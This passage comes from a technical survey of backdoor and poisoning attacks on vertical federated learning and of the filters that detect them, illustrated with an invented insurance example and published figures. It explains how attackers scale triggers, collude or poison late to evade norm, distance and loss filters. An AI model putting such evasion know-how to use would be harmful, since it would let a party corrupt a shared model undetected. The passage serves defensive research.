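Such small changes can still produce a clear signal because the top model can combine them. Suppose the trigger covers 64 positions whose values vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we reverse the sign of every value that the trigger lowers and then add all 64, the total has a standard deviation of √64 = 8 among honest customers. The trigger raises this total by 64 × 0.4 = 25.6, or 3.2 standard deviations. The top model can learn to compute something like this total during training. The insurer cannot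 check for a high total because it does not know which positions and signs to use. However, values in real embeddings are not independent, and Zhao and colleagues note that adding the pattern can still produce embeddings unlike any honest ones.

During training, the VILLAIN attacker randomly deletes parts of the trigger mask and rescales the pattern by a factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so that the top model doesn't learn only one exact version of the trigger. At prediction time, the attacker sends the unmodified pattern. Before the attack begins, the attacker also raises the learning rate of its bottom model to gain influence over the top model, as some label inference attacks do.

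Bai and colleagues compared this design with a replacement trigger, using the same label inference method for both. On CIFAR-10, the additive trigger succeeded in 98.7% of cases and the replacement trigger in 23.7%. The figures were 99.6% and 64.6% on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, and 100% and 96.5% on MNIST. These results do not show that adding is generally better than replacing, because the replacement trigger was a short, fixed sequence of ones and minus ones that the attacker did not vary during training. The vector used by He and colleagues is a much stronger form of replacement, since it replaces the whole embedding and starts from real examples of the target class.

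The backdoor stabilised after two to nine passes through the data. It also worked when the active party combined embeddings without joining them end to end. When the active party kept only the smallest value at each position, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 83%. The lowest success rate with two parties was 71%, on tabular bank marketing data, when the active party averaged the embeddings.

### How strength affects concealment

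The parameter β lets the attacker choose between a stronger trigger and a less visible one. In an invented example, the wearable provider's honest embedding for a high-risk applicant is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1), and the pattern is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The provider can add the pattern at strength 1 or multiply it by 3 first.

Suppose the top model, given all the honest data, scores "high risk" two points above "low risk", and each unit of trigger strength reduces this lead by one point.

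| Strength | Embedding the provider sends | Length | Lead of "high risk" over "low risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1) | 1.49 | 2 points |
| 1 | (1.4, 0.3, −0.1, 0.6) | 1.56 | 1 point |
| 3 | (2.4, 1.3, −1.1, −0.4) | 2.97 | −1 point |

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For the honest embedding, this is √(0.81 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 1.21) = √2.22, or about 1.49.

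At strength 1, the length hardly changes. If the provider's honest embeddings usually have lengths between 1 and 2, a length of 1.56 would not look odd to the insurer. But the trigger is too weak to change the model's prediction of "high risk". At strength 3, the attack works, but the length almost doubles to 2.97, and the first value rises from 0.9 to 2.4. An insurer that checks for unusual embeddings has a good chance of noticing this one.

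Length is also a poor measure of whether a weak trigger is present. The pattern raises some values and lowers others, so part of its effect on the length cancels out. For this applicant, the squared length at strength s is

2.22 − 0.8s + s²

At strength 0.8, the last two terms cancel. The provider would send (1.3, 0.2, 0.0, 0.7), which has the same length as the honest embedding even though every value has changed. Another applicant's embedding would give a different result, so the provider could not rely on the lengths matching for everyone.

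The attacker can escape the trade-off only by making the top model more sensitive to the pattern, so that a trigger of the same strength has more effect. The attacker can do this by poisoning more samples, varying the trigger during training and making the model depend more on the attacker's embeddings. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the attacks that worked well generally remained easy to detect, and the ones that were harder to detect mostly failed.

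### Two attacks named BadVFL

Two different attacks share the name BadVFL, one by Naseri and colleagues and the other by Xuan and colleagues. In both, the attacker changes its own data, and its bottom model computes embeddings from the changed data. Every embedding the attacker sends is therefore a real output of its bottom model, but the attacker has less direct control over what the top model receives.

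Zhao and colleagues found that triggers in the data were generally weaker than triggers in the embedding, and suggest that the bottom model weakens the signal. A larger trigger can make up for this. When Bai and colleagues put their trigger in the images instead of the embeddings, the success rate on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, rose from 42% with the smallest trigger they tried to 99% with the largest. On CIFAR-10, it was above 95% at every size.

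Xuan and colleagues address the problem that honest data already explain the label. The attacker first finds some samples that seem to belong to the target class. For each of them, it replaces its own data with data from a randomly chosen sample in the same batch, then adds the trigger. In the insurance example, a low-risk customer's record would contain somebody else's activity data plus the trigger. The activity data in the poisoned records then have little in common except the trigger, while the label is always "low risk".

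For pictures, the trigger was a white square in the centre, and for film reviews it was a fixed word in the middle of the text. Xuan and colleagues left out the replacement step to test how much it matters.

| Dataset | Success rate with replacement | Success rate without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 46% |
| ImageNet | 93% | 44% |
| Breast tissue images | 99% | 88% |
| Film reviews | 99% | 63% |

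The difference is large on three of the four datasets, which supports the argument about the factor (1 − p). Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on the two photo collections and the film reviews. Results were much the same whether the replacement data came from the same batch or from the whole dataset.

Poisoning more samples can weaken this attack. On ImageNet, the success rate fell once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the training data. Xuan and colleagues explain that the attacker then sends so much mismatched data that the top model relies more on the other party. In an insurance model, the provider would be training the insurer's top model to give less weight to activity data, including the trigger.

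Naseri and colleagues use a less direct method, which fits the common principle only loosely. The attacker chooses a target class and a source class, whose samples it wants the model to misclassify. Suppose the source class is "medium risk" and the target class is "low risk". The attacker copies some medium-risk customers' data and adds a trigger to the copies. It then alters the data of some real low-risk customers so that their embeddings resemble those of the triggered copies. During training, the top model learns to associate such embeddings with low risk. When a medium-risk applicant's data later contain the trigger, they produce a similar embedding, so the model classifies the applicant as low risk.

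The attacker uses a saliency map to decide where to put the trigger. The map shows how much a small change to each part of an image would affect a classifier's loss. The attacker cannot compute it from the real top model, so it uses the substitute classifier it trained for label inference. On CIFAR-10, choosing the position this way raised the attack's success rate from 62% with random placement to 85%. The success rate was 85% with a trigger of five by five pixels and 79% with one of three by three.

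The attack works by making two classes harder to distinguish, so a stronger attack also reduces accuracy on clean inputs more. When the attacker altered 1% of the target class in CIFAR-10, the success rate was 61% and clean accuracy stayed at 81%. With 50% altered, the success rate was 93% but clean accuracy fell to 70%.

An attacker can reduce this drawback by choosing two classes that already have similar embeddings. Altering only 5% of the target class gave a success rate of 84% with dogs and cats, compared with 72% with the randomly chosen aeroplanes and cars. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with dogs and cats. This helps only an attacker who is free to choose the classes. A provider that wants high-risk applicants to be classified as low-risk may have to work with two very different groups.

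The four groups' published results for their own attacks are not directly comparable, because each group used its own networks and label inference. Their poisoning rates also need conversion, because Naseri and colleagues give theirs as a share of the target class, while the others give theirs as a share of the whole training set. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so altering 10% of one class means altering about 1% of all samples.

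| Attack | What the attacker changes | Samples poisoned | Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Replaces the embedding | Very few | Up to 94% across four datasets | Almost no change |
| Bai and colleagues | Adds a pattern to the embedding | 1% | 98.7% | 78.3% and 76.9% |
| Xuan and colleagues | Replaces its data, then adds a trigger | 1% | 95.0% | 81.0% and 80.7% |
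| Naseri and colleagues | Alters data to bring two classes together | About 1% | 85% | 81% and 77% |

Naseri and colleagues' attack links one source class to one target class, while the other three attacks are meant to work on samples from any class.

### Several parties sharing a trigger

An attacker that controls several parties can divide the trigger among them. Lee and colleagues developed such an attack in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, mainly for networks of devices such as sensors and drones. In their standard test, ten parties each hold a slice of every picture, and the attacker controls five of them.

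The colluding parties exchange their slices, and each one infers which samples belong to the target class. They then vote and poison only the samples that a majority selected. For these samples, each party replaces its slice with an artificial one that resembles the target class and adds its share of the trigger.

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the trigger. In one, the parties split a single large pattern according to which part of the image each holds, so some may get none of it. In the other, each party adds its own small trigger at a varying position. The single pattern succeeded 93% of the time on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74% and 95% for the small triggers. Results for the small triggers also varied much more between runs. Lee and colleagues think the changing positions make the pattern harder for the top model to learn.

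The attack needed both the vote and the artificial data. Without the vote, each party poisoned the samples on its own list, so the top model often received only part of the trigger. The success rate of the small triggers fell from 99% to 34% on CIFAR-10, and from 74% to almost zero on MNIST. When the parties kept their real data, the success rate of the single pattern on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 12%.

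When Lee and colleagues increased the number of colluding parties from two to four and then eight, the attack generally became stronger, even though the total area of the trigger stayed the same. Dividing the trigger may not be the cause, because eight parties out of ten also supply most of the top model's input, which would help any attack.

Dividing the trigger between parties makes each party's contribution less conspicuous. In the four-number example, the provider needed strength 3 to change the prediction. If the healthcare centre joins the attack with the same embedding, pattern and influence, each party needs only strength 1.5. The squared length of each embedding is then 2.22 − 1.2 + 2.25 = 3.27, so its length is 1.81 instead of 2.97. If honest embeddings usually have lengths up to 2, both parties' embeddings would pass a check on length.

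Collusion also makes it harder to find attackers by assuming that most embeddings come from honest parties and looking for the one that does not fit. Cho and colleagues assume in their defence that fewer than half of the parties are attackers. Lee and colleagues' standard test has five attackers among ten parties, which is just outside this limit.

How realistic such cooperation is depends on the setting. Someone who has hijacked several drones can easily make them cooperate. In the insurance example, the wearable provider and the healthcare centre would have to share their customers' records with each other, which vertical federated learning is supposed to make unnecessary. They would also need to want the same result. Zhao and colleagues found that attackers with a common target strengthened each other, while those with different targets interfered with each other.

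### An attack without a trigger

In the attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues, the attacker follows the rules throughout training, adding no trigger and changing none of its data, but it records the embeddings that its bottom model produces. After training, it groups these embeddings and uses a few labelled examples to match each group to a class. In the main tests, it had only one labelled example per class.

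The attacker then finds the centre of the target-class embeddings, as He and colleagues' attacker does, and uses it at prediction time. Write t for this centre. The attacker replaces the true embedding with

a·t + r

where a is an amplification factor and r is a small random vector. For a favoured high-risk applicant, the wearable provider would in effect send an exaggerated description of a typical low-risk customer.

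The amplification offsets the honest parties' influence on the prediction. If three honest parties and one attacker send embeddings of similar size, a factor of 3 gives the attacker about as much weight as the other three together. In the tests, the success rate rose quickly until the factor was slightly above the ratio of honest parties to attackers. It usually fell sharply once the factor was more than twice that ratio, partly because an extreme embedding can push the prediction into some other wrong class. The random vector varies the embedding the attacker sends, and a moderate amount of randomness also increased the success rate.

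With four passive parties, one of them malicious, the attack succeeded in 94% of cases on MNIST, 86% on Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing pictures), 85% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CINIC-10. The success rate fell as the number of parties grew, but less than proportionally. On CINIC-10, it was still 54% with 32 passive parties.

Liu, Lou and colleagues also tested VILLAIN, Naseri and colleagues' BadVFL and He and colleagues' attack, and found success rates between 0% and 12% on the same four datasets. These results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Bai and colleagues reported 100% for VILLAIN on MNIST with four parties, while Liu, Lou and colleagues measured 2%. One likely reason is a difference in label inference. All the attacks in the newer test had almost the same inference accuracy, about 55% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they used a common method. VILLAIN's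 own method had been right for 95% of the samples it selected on MNIST. The comparison therefore shows that attacks that plant a trigger do badly when the attacker knows few labels, but it is weaker evidence of how they perform with their own inference methods.

On Criteo, a two-class dataset of advertisement clicks, every attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. This may reflect the model more than the attacks, since a model that nearly always predicts the target class would give the same result.

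This is closer to impersonation than to a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker has not trained the model to respond to a hidden signal. The result also affects how to interpret attacks that do poison the training. The trigger used by He and colleagues starts from a similar centre and also uses a scaling factor. If such a vector can often force the prediction in a cleanly trained model, some of the success that researchers attribute to poisoning may not come from it. To measure how much poisoning contributes, they would have to send the same vector to a model trained without the attack.

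The triggerless attack leaves the insurer with much less to detect. The training data contain no poisoned samples to filter out, and the top model contains no planted shortcut to find. The model is right to treat a typical low-risk embedding as evidence of low risk, and if the insurer trained it not to, it would lose the benefit of the activity data. The insurer therefore has to recognise, when an application arrives, that the embedding does not belong to that applicant.

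## Rejecting embeddings with unusual size or values

The simplest way to look for a trigger is to check whether an embedding contains unusually large numbers, or numbers unlike those in similar customers' embeddings. The insurer can do this without seeing the supplier's data or knowing what the trigger looks like. A filter based on this check removes suspect customers from a batch during training and stops suspect embeddings from reaching the top model at prediction time.

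### What the filter measures

Write e₁ to e_d for the d numbers in an embedding e. The insurer can measure its length, its largest value or its distance from other embeddings of the same class:

length = √(e₁² + … + e_d²)

largest value = the largest of |e₁|, …, |e_d|

class distance = ‖e − m_c‖

Here m_c is the centre of class c, for example the average of its embeddings. The filter then works as follows:

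1. The insurer collects a reference set of embeddings from the same supplier, ideally ones it believes to be honest.
2. It measures each of them and sorts the results.
3. It chooses a threshold, such as the 99th percentile, which 99% of the reference embeddings do not exceed.
4. It measures each new embedding and rejects it if the result is above the threshold.

Class distance requires a label, which the insurer has only for training customers. For a new applicant, the insurer could use the class that the top model predicts, but a successful trigger makes the model predict the target class, low risk. The insurer would then compare the triggered embedding with real low-risk embeddings, and some triggers produce embeddings that resemble those.

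An insurer could also set a separate threshold for every position in the embedding, but this causes many false alarms. If an honest embedding has d values, each with an independent 1% chance of exceeding its threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^d. This is 4% for four values, 63% for 100 (the size Zhao and colleagues use for tabular data) and 99% for 512 (the size they use for images). To reject only 1% of honest embeddings with 512 values, the insurer would need thresholds that only about one honest value in 51,000 exceeded, and a large trigger could stay below thresholds that high.

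The insurer loses one example when it rejects a customer from the training data. If it rejects an applicant's embedding, it must refuse the application, assess it by hand or find a substitute embedding.

### A length threshold of 2.5

In the four-number example, the honest embedding has a length of 1.49. Adding the trigger raises this to 1.56 at strength 1 and 2.97 at strength 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the filter rejects the embedding with the strong trigger and accepts the one with the weak trigger. The weak trigger does no harm because the model still predicts "high risk".

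However, the provider can choose a strength in between. "High risk" loses its lead at strength 2. The squared length at strength s is 2.22 − 0.8s + s², which stays below 2.5² = 6.25 until s reaches about 2.45. At strength 2.4, the trigger changes the prediction, and the embedding has a length of 2.46 and still passes.

The insurer can lower the threshold but will then reject more honest applicants. Suppose honest lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

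| Length threshold | Strongest trigger that passes | Does it change the prediction? | Honest applicants rejected per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.45 | Yes | 62 |
| 2.1 | 1.93 | No | 668 |
| 1.55 | 0.99 | No | 4,503 |

A threshold of 2.1 protects the prediction for this applicant but rejects more than ten times as many honest applicants as 2.5. If the provider used a trigger for 20 applicants and the filter caught them all, 97% of the alarms would still be false.

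Even this threshold does not protect borderline cases. If an applicant had the same provider embedding but "high risk" led by only half a point, a trigger of strength 0.6 would change the prediction. The embedding's length would then be 1.45, which is shorter than it would be without the trigger.

### What the attack papers tested

He and colleagues' replacement trigger passed their own test for unusual length and values, but this is weak evidence against such filters in general. A fair test needs a stricter threshold, because the attacker keeps the trigger within the maximum length and values of clean embeddings, and a filter that rejects only embeddings above those maximums is certain to accept it.

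Li and colleagues nevertheless judged this attack the only one of five data-poisoning attacks on SplitVFL to achieve what they call imperceptibility, because it limits how far the trigger can differ from normal embeddings.

Naseri and colleagues tested a stricter filter against their own attack. It runs the Isolation Forest algorithm on each party's embeddings, one class at a time. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values and gives high anomaly scores to points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The server excludes the p% of each class with the highest scores when it computes gradients and updates the top model. The filter therefore removes a fixed share of the samples instead of those beyond a fixed distance.

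The test used CIFAR-10 with two parties, and the attacker began poisoning after round 60. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 34%, while clean accuracy fell from 77% to 75%.

This is a useful reduction, but Naseri and colleagues gave the server an advantage by setting p to the exact share of the target class that the attacker had poisoned, which a real insurer would have to guess. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so an attacker that poisons 10% of one class alters 500 images. A server that discarded only 9% of that class would leave at least 50 poisoned images, and 50 were enough for a 61% success rate in an undefended test. A server that did not know the target class would also have to filter all ten classes. At 10%, it would discard 5,000 images, at least 4,500 of them unpoisoned.

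The filter also needs a lot of computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of samples. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 to every embedding reduced the attack's success rate almost as much, to 42%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The server can add the noise without knowing how many samples the attacker has poisoned.

### Why filters miss triggers

An attacker can design a trigger that keeps poisoned embeddings within the range of honest ones. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* argues that its stronger trigger moves the poisoned embeddings closer to those of the target class, making them harder for the server to distinguish. If so, a filter that measures distance from the class would find little difference to detect.

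Hu and colleagues plotted a batch of CIFAR-10 embeddings and similarly found that those poisoned by VILLAIN, the attack that adds a small pattern to the true embedding, were close to honest ones with the same label. They concluded that a server would struggle to separate the two from the embeddings alone. But they made the plot with t-SNE, which reduces each embedding to a point on a flat map. This method is designed to keep neighbours together but does not reliably preserve lengths or distances, so two embeddings could be close on the map and still differ in a way that a direct measurement would detect.

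Poisoned training data can also distort the reference set. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 training customers are low risk and the provider has put a trigger on 500 of them, which gives each of their embeddings a length of 2.97. Those 500 are 1% of all customers but 5% of the low-risk class. If hardly any honest embeddings are longer than 2.97, the 99th percentile for low-risk customers will be 2.97, and the filter will reject none of the 500. Comparing customers within a class therefore makes contamination worse when a clean-label attacker puts all its triggers in one class.

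The median is more robust. If 5% of the embeddings are malicious and all lie at the top end, the overall median falls at about the 53rd percentile of the honest embeddings instead of the 50th. This helps the insurer find the centre of a class, but it must still decide how far from the centre an honest customer's embedding can be. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every defence they reviewed that was designed for VFL relies, directly or indirectly, on clean reference embeddings. They consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has these.

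Embeddings also change during training, as each party updates its bottom model. If the average honest length grew from 1.5 to 2.2 and the spread stayed the same, a threshold of 2.5 would reject 23% of honest embeddings instead of 0.6%. The insurer can't avoid this by using only early embeddings as a reference. Those embeddings are clean if the attacker waits until late in training, but by then they are out of date. Comparing a customer's latest embedding with older ones is also unreliable because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the attacker can poison different customers in each pass through the data. Drift matters less after training ends if the supplier keeps using the same bottom model.

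Finally, length and individual values ignore how the numbers normally vary together. Suppose that two values in the provider's embedding have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The pair (1, 1) is then common and the pair (1, −1) is very rare, although both have a length of 1.41 and contain only ordinary values. A measure called the Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

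D² = (e − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − m)

Here m is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. D² is about 1 for the first pair and 20 for the second. If the values follow a bell curve, 59% of honest pairs have a higher D² than (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 has a D² above 20.

### Distance from the centre before and after a transformation

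Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, tested a distance filter on raw embeddings and then on transformed ones. In their main experiments, one of the four parties was malicious and poisoned 1% of the training embeddings from round 80 of 120.

In the simplest version, the server joins the parties' embeddings, takes the median at each position and keeps only the half of the samples closest to these medians. With this filter, five attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded between 45% and 67% of the time. The attack by Naseri and colleagues succeeded 60% of the time with the filter and 47% with no defence.

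One likely reason is that the filter uses a single centre for all ten classes, so an embedding's distance from it may depend more on its class than on a trigger. Joining the embeddings also makes an unusual length in one of them harder to detect. If four parties each send an embedding of length 1.5, the joined embedding has a length of 3. If one party instead sends an embedding almost twice as long, at 2.97, the joined length rises by only about a third, to 3.95.

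Trimming extreme values at each position did not stop the attacks either. On CIFAR-10, it reduced VILLAIN's success rate from 76% to 57% and that of He and colleagues' attack from 72% to 60%. On ImageNette, it reduced VILLAIN's success rate from 77% to 57% but also lowered clean accuracy from 71% to 54%.

The full method transforms the joined embeddings before it measures distance. A technique called UMAP first compresses each embedding to two numbers while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. A second step expands these again by adding combinations of the numbers, such as their product, which can make a small difference easier to see. The server then finds the radius R around the median that contains half of the samples, and enlarges it to

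R′ = (1 + 1/(α + σ)) R

where σ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and α is set to 1.5. If the embeddings hardly vary, the radius grows by up to two-thirds, so that the filter keeps more honest samples. If they vary a lot, which may be a sign of poisoning, it grows less.

With this method, the five attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time, and clean accuracy was 83% to 87%. The poisoned embeddings therefore differed detectably from clean ones, in a way that distance in the raw data did not reveal.

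One of the five attackers knew the filter's centre and radius, and used binary search to find the strongest trigger that would still pass. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 8%, compared with 79% without a defence. When three of eight parties were malicious, the rate rose to 14%. This is a harder test than most filters are given, but the attacker adjusted only the strength of its trigger. A more capable attacker could also change the trigger's pattern to suit the transformation.

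### How visible are the attacks that work?

Zhao and colleagues disagree that these triggers are well hidden. A threshold at the 99th percentile was enough to catch the replacement trigger of He and colleagues, which Li and colleagues had singled out for its concealment.

To compare attacks, Zhao and colleagues give each embedding a stealthiness score based on its largest value, r:

S = min(1, 2(1 − F(r)))

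F(r) is the share of reference embeddings from the same party whose largest value is no greater than r. An embedding scores 1 if it is at or below the median, 0.5 at the 75th percentile and 0.02 at the 99th. A low score is suspicious. One version of the test takes its reference embeddings from training samples of the same class as the sample being tested. The other uses all training samples, so it also works for new applicants whose class is unknown.

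They then measured how well the score separated clean from triggered embeddings, using ROC-AUC. At any given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of triggered embeddings that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean embeddings that are flagged. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered embedding is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

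For example, suppose that four clean embeddings have lengths of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6, and two triggered ones have lengths of 2.3 and 2.97. The triggered embedding is longer in seven of the eight possible pairs of one triggered and one clean embedding, so the ROC-AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

Zhao and colleagues found scores close to 1.0 for attacks that worked well and between 0.6 and 0.7 for attacks with a success rate below 20%. The version of the score that needs no labels gave similar results to the version that uses labels, with a correlation of up to 0.98. An insurer could therefore use it on new applicants.

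The difference between these values is large in practice. If the scores of clean and triggered embeddings follow bell curves of equal width, and the insurer accepts a false positive rate of 1%, a filter with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 would catch about 83% of triggered embeddings, while one with 0.65 would catch about 4%. But even the better filter would mostly flag honest applicants if triggers were rare. Among 10,000 honest applicants and 20 triggered ones, it would flag about 100 honest applicants and 17 triggered ones.

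### Can an attacker hide better?

The results suggest that at least one attack paper, by He and colleagues, relied on a filter that was too weak. This criticism applies less to Naseri and colleagues, whose filter had more information than a real insurer would have and still left the attack with a success rate of 34%. An insurer may find it harder than Zhao and colleagues did to set a stricter threshold, because researchers who run the attack themselves know which embeddings are clean.

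It's less clear whether every successful attack must be conspicuous. Of the nine attacks Zhao and colleagues examined, only VILLAIN and the attack by He and colleagues limit how unusual the embeddings can be. The other seven have no such limit, so it is not surprising that the successful ones were easy to detect. VILLAIN hardly worked in these tests. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10%, about what a ten-class model that ignored the trigger would score under their method of counting. The tests therefore show little about how visible VILLAIN would be when it succeeds.

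In theory, a trigger can be much easier for the top model to detect than for a length filter. In the earlier example, a trigger that changes 64 independent values by 0.4 each shifts the top model's total by 3.2 standard deviations. A length filter uses only the sum of the squared values. If each honest value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this sum averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. The trigger adds 64 × 0.4², or about 10, on average, which is less than one standard deviation. A threshold that rejected 1% of honest embeddings would catch fewer than one in ten triggered ones.

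The Mahalanobis distance would do no better here, because independent values have no correlations for a fixed pattern to violate. The values in real embeddings are correlated, so a fixed pattern may be easier to notice. The attacker could reduce this risk by choosing a pattern that follows the correlations in its own embeddings, which it can measure as well as the insurer can.

A length filter at prediction time could also catch some versions of the triggerless attack, although Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that detection-based defences are ineffective against it. With three honest parties and an amplification factor of about 3, the attack lengthens a typical target-class embedding from 1.5 to 4.5, which even a loose filter would reject.

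The attack may be much harder to notice with only one honest party. If the required factor still depends on the ratio of honest parties to attackers, it would be only slightly above 1. At a factor of 1.2, the embedding's length would be 1.8, well within the honest range. The attacker can also send fewer false embeddings by inferring each applicant's class from its own embeddings and altering only those that seem to belong to a chosen class. For a favoured high-risk applicant, the insurer would then receive what looks like an ordinary low-risk embedding and could not tell from its length or values that it describes somebody else.

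## Filtering training samples by repetition and by loss

A poisoned embedding can be detectable during training even if its length and values are ordinary. An attacker that replaces embeddings with a fixed vector sends nearly the same numbers for many customers, and a top model that has learned a trigger fits the poisoned customers' labels unusually well. FILTER, the defence by Hu and colleagues, has one filter for each sign. It is designed to stop an attacker that already knows some training labels and can choose when to start poisoning.

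### Looking for near-identical embeddings

The first filter compares embeddings that come from the same party and have the same label. For two low-risk customers i and j, it measures the distance

d = ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

In each batch, the insurer groups these embeddings one at a time. An embedding joins an existing group if it is closer than a threshold τ to the group's centre, and otherwise starts a new one. For each party, the insurer then gives random labels to the customers in the largest group with more than one member. The repeated vector no longer appears consistently with "low risk", so the top model cannot learn to connect the two.

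Hu and colleagues set τ to 0.001, which is tiny if embedding values are around 1. The attacker poisoned 3% of each 256-sample batch, so a replacement attack produced about eight nearly identical embeddings per batch. Two honest embeddings would rarely be that close.

This filter cannot find an additive trigger. If the provider adds the same trigger E to two honest embeddings h₁ and h₂, the trigger cancels out of the difference:

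(h₁ + E) − (h₂ + E) = h₁ − h₂

The poisoned embeddings are exactly as far from one another as the honest ones were, but looser grouping methods can sometimes separate poisoned embeddings from honest ones. When Chen and colleagues split each class into two clusters, they identified VILLAIN's poisoned samples perfectly on CIFAR-10 but hardly better than chance on CINIC-10.

A replacement attacker could also add noise to its copies. If an embedding has 64 values and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, most pairs of copies will be more than 0.001 apart. Hu and colleagues argue that too much noise would weaken the backdoor, and the replacement attack failed on four of their five datasets when they added noise. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, the attack worked with noise, but the filter still caught it. A harder test would increase the noise on CIFAR-10 until either the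 attack or the filter failed.

Legitimate duplicates could cause false alarms. If several low-risk customers never wore their device, their activity data might be identical and produce identical embeddings. The insurer would then randomise the labels of real customers.

### Why anti-backdoor learning fails when poisoning starts late

The second filter adapts a method for ordinary centralised training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained image classifiers on poisoned data and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the loss on poisoned samples fell almost to zero within two epochs, or passes through the data, for six of nine attacks. A trigger is easier to learn because it is a simple, consistent clue, whereas real pictures of a class vary.

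Their defence first widens this gap. Whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5, the training step pushes it back up. This keeps clean samples near 0.5, but the model learns many poisoned samples so quickly that their loss still drops well below that level. After 20 of 100 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, the defender trains the model normally on the other 99% and increases the loss on the isolated samples, which weakens the link between trigger and target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR from 98% to 8% without reducing clean accuracy.

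The method assumes that the poisoned samples are in the dataset from the beginning. In vertical federated learning, the wearable provider can send honest embeddings for the first 80 epochs. The 1% of customers that the insurer isolated at epoch 20 would then just be easy to classify, and the provider would later poison customers among the 99% that the insurer had decided to trust. The provider could also poison different customers in each epoch, which would make any fixed list of suspects out of date.

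Waiting longer before choosing the suspect samples does not solve the problem. Li, Koren and colleagues found that after about epoch 20, many clean samples also have a low loss, so filtering on loss alone becomes very inaccurate.

Hu and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning on CIFAR-10 against attacks that started at different epochs. With this defence, the attack success rate was 99.9% for the replacement attack of He and colleagues, which started at epoch 80, and 83% for the attack of Naseri and colleagues, which started at epoch 60. It was 67% for VILLAIN, which started at epoch 14. If the defence selected suspect samples at epoch 20, as in the original method, late poisoning cannot be the only reason it failed, because VILLAIN had already started by then.

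### Comparing the losses of two top models

FILTER lets the attack succeed at first. Near the end of training, the insurer starts a second top model with random parameters and tries to train it only on clean samples. In the main experiments, the process was as follows:

1. At epoch 85, the insurer trains the new model on the 15% of each batch with the highest loss under the old model. Poisoned samples should have a low loss by then, so few of them should be included.
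2. From epoch 86, the insurer uses both models to score every sample and trains the new model on those with the highest scores. The share it uses rises each epoch, to 62% at epoch 90 and about 90% at epoch 98.
3. From epoch 98, the insurer also trains the new model on the 10% of samples with the lowest scores, but shuffles their labels first. This step, called unlearning, is meant to break any remaining link between the trigger and the target class.

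After training, the insurer uses the new model for predictions. The suppliers receive gradients from the old model throughout, so the new model does not affect how their bottom models learn.

The score in the second step is

score = L_old / |L_old − L_new|

where L_old and L_new are the sample's losses under the two models. A poisoned sample should have a low loss under the old model, which knows the trigger, and a high loss under the new one. This makes the numerator small and the denominator large, so the score is low. These invented losses show how the formula works and where it can go wrong:

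| Sample | Loss, old model | Loss, new model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean customer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Poisoned customer | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.014 |
| Clean customer who is hard to classify | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.3 |
| Clean customer whom the old model fits very closely | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Poisoned customer whose trigger resembles a normal low-risk embedding | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

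The formula clearly separates the first two customers. The third customer's two losses differ by 1.5, about as much as the poisoned customer's, so a filter based only on the difference would confuse those two customers. This is why the score is a ratio. When Hu and colleagues tried a filter based on the squared difference, VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 31%, compared with 11% when they used the ratio.

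The fourth customer is a false alarm. A model that has trained for 85 epochs may fit many clean samples this closely. The unlearning step can't avoid false alarms anyway, because 10% of a batch is about 26 samples and only about eight are poisoned. Hu and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little damage, since the new model already tends to get low-scoring samples wrong.

The fifth customer is an attack that the filter misses. The trigger used by He and colleagues starts from a typical target-class embedding, so even a model that has never learned the backdoor may classify the customer as low risk. Both losses are then low, and the sample looks clean. This may explain why the loss filter alone did so badly against that attack.

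### Results on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues tested FILTER on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and two tables of financial data. Two parties each held half of the features, and each result is an average of five runs. They used the three attacks already mentioned and a simple one that overwrites a few positions in the embedding with ones and minus ones. They also tested four other defences, including the confusional autoencoder.

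| Attack | Start of poisoning | ASR without and with FILTER | Clean accuracy without and with FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | Epoch 14 | 91.0% and 10.5% | 72.3% and 70.7% |
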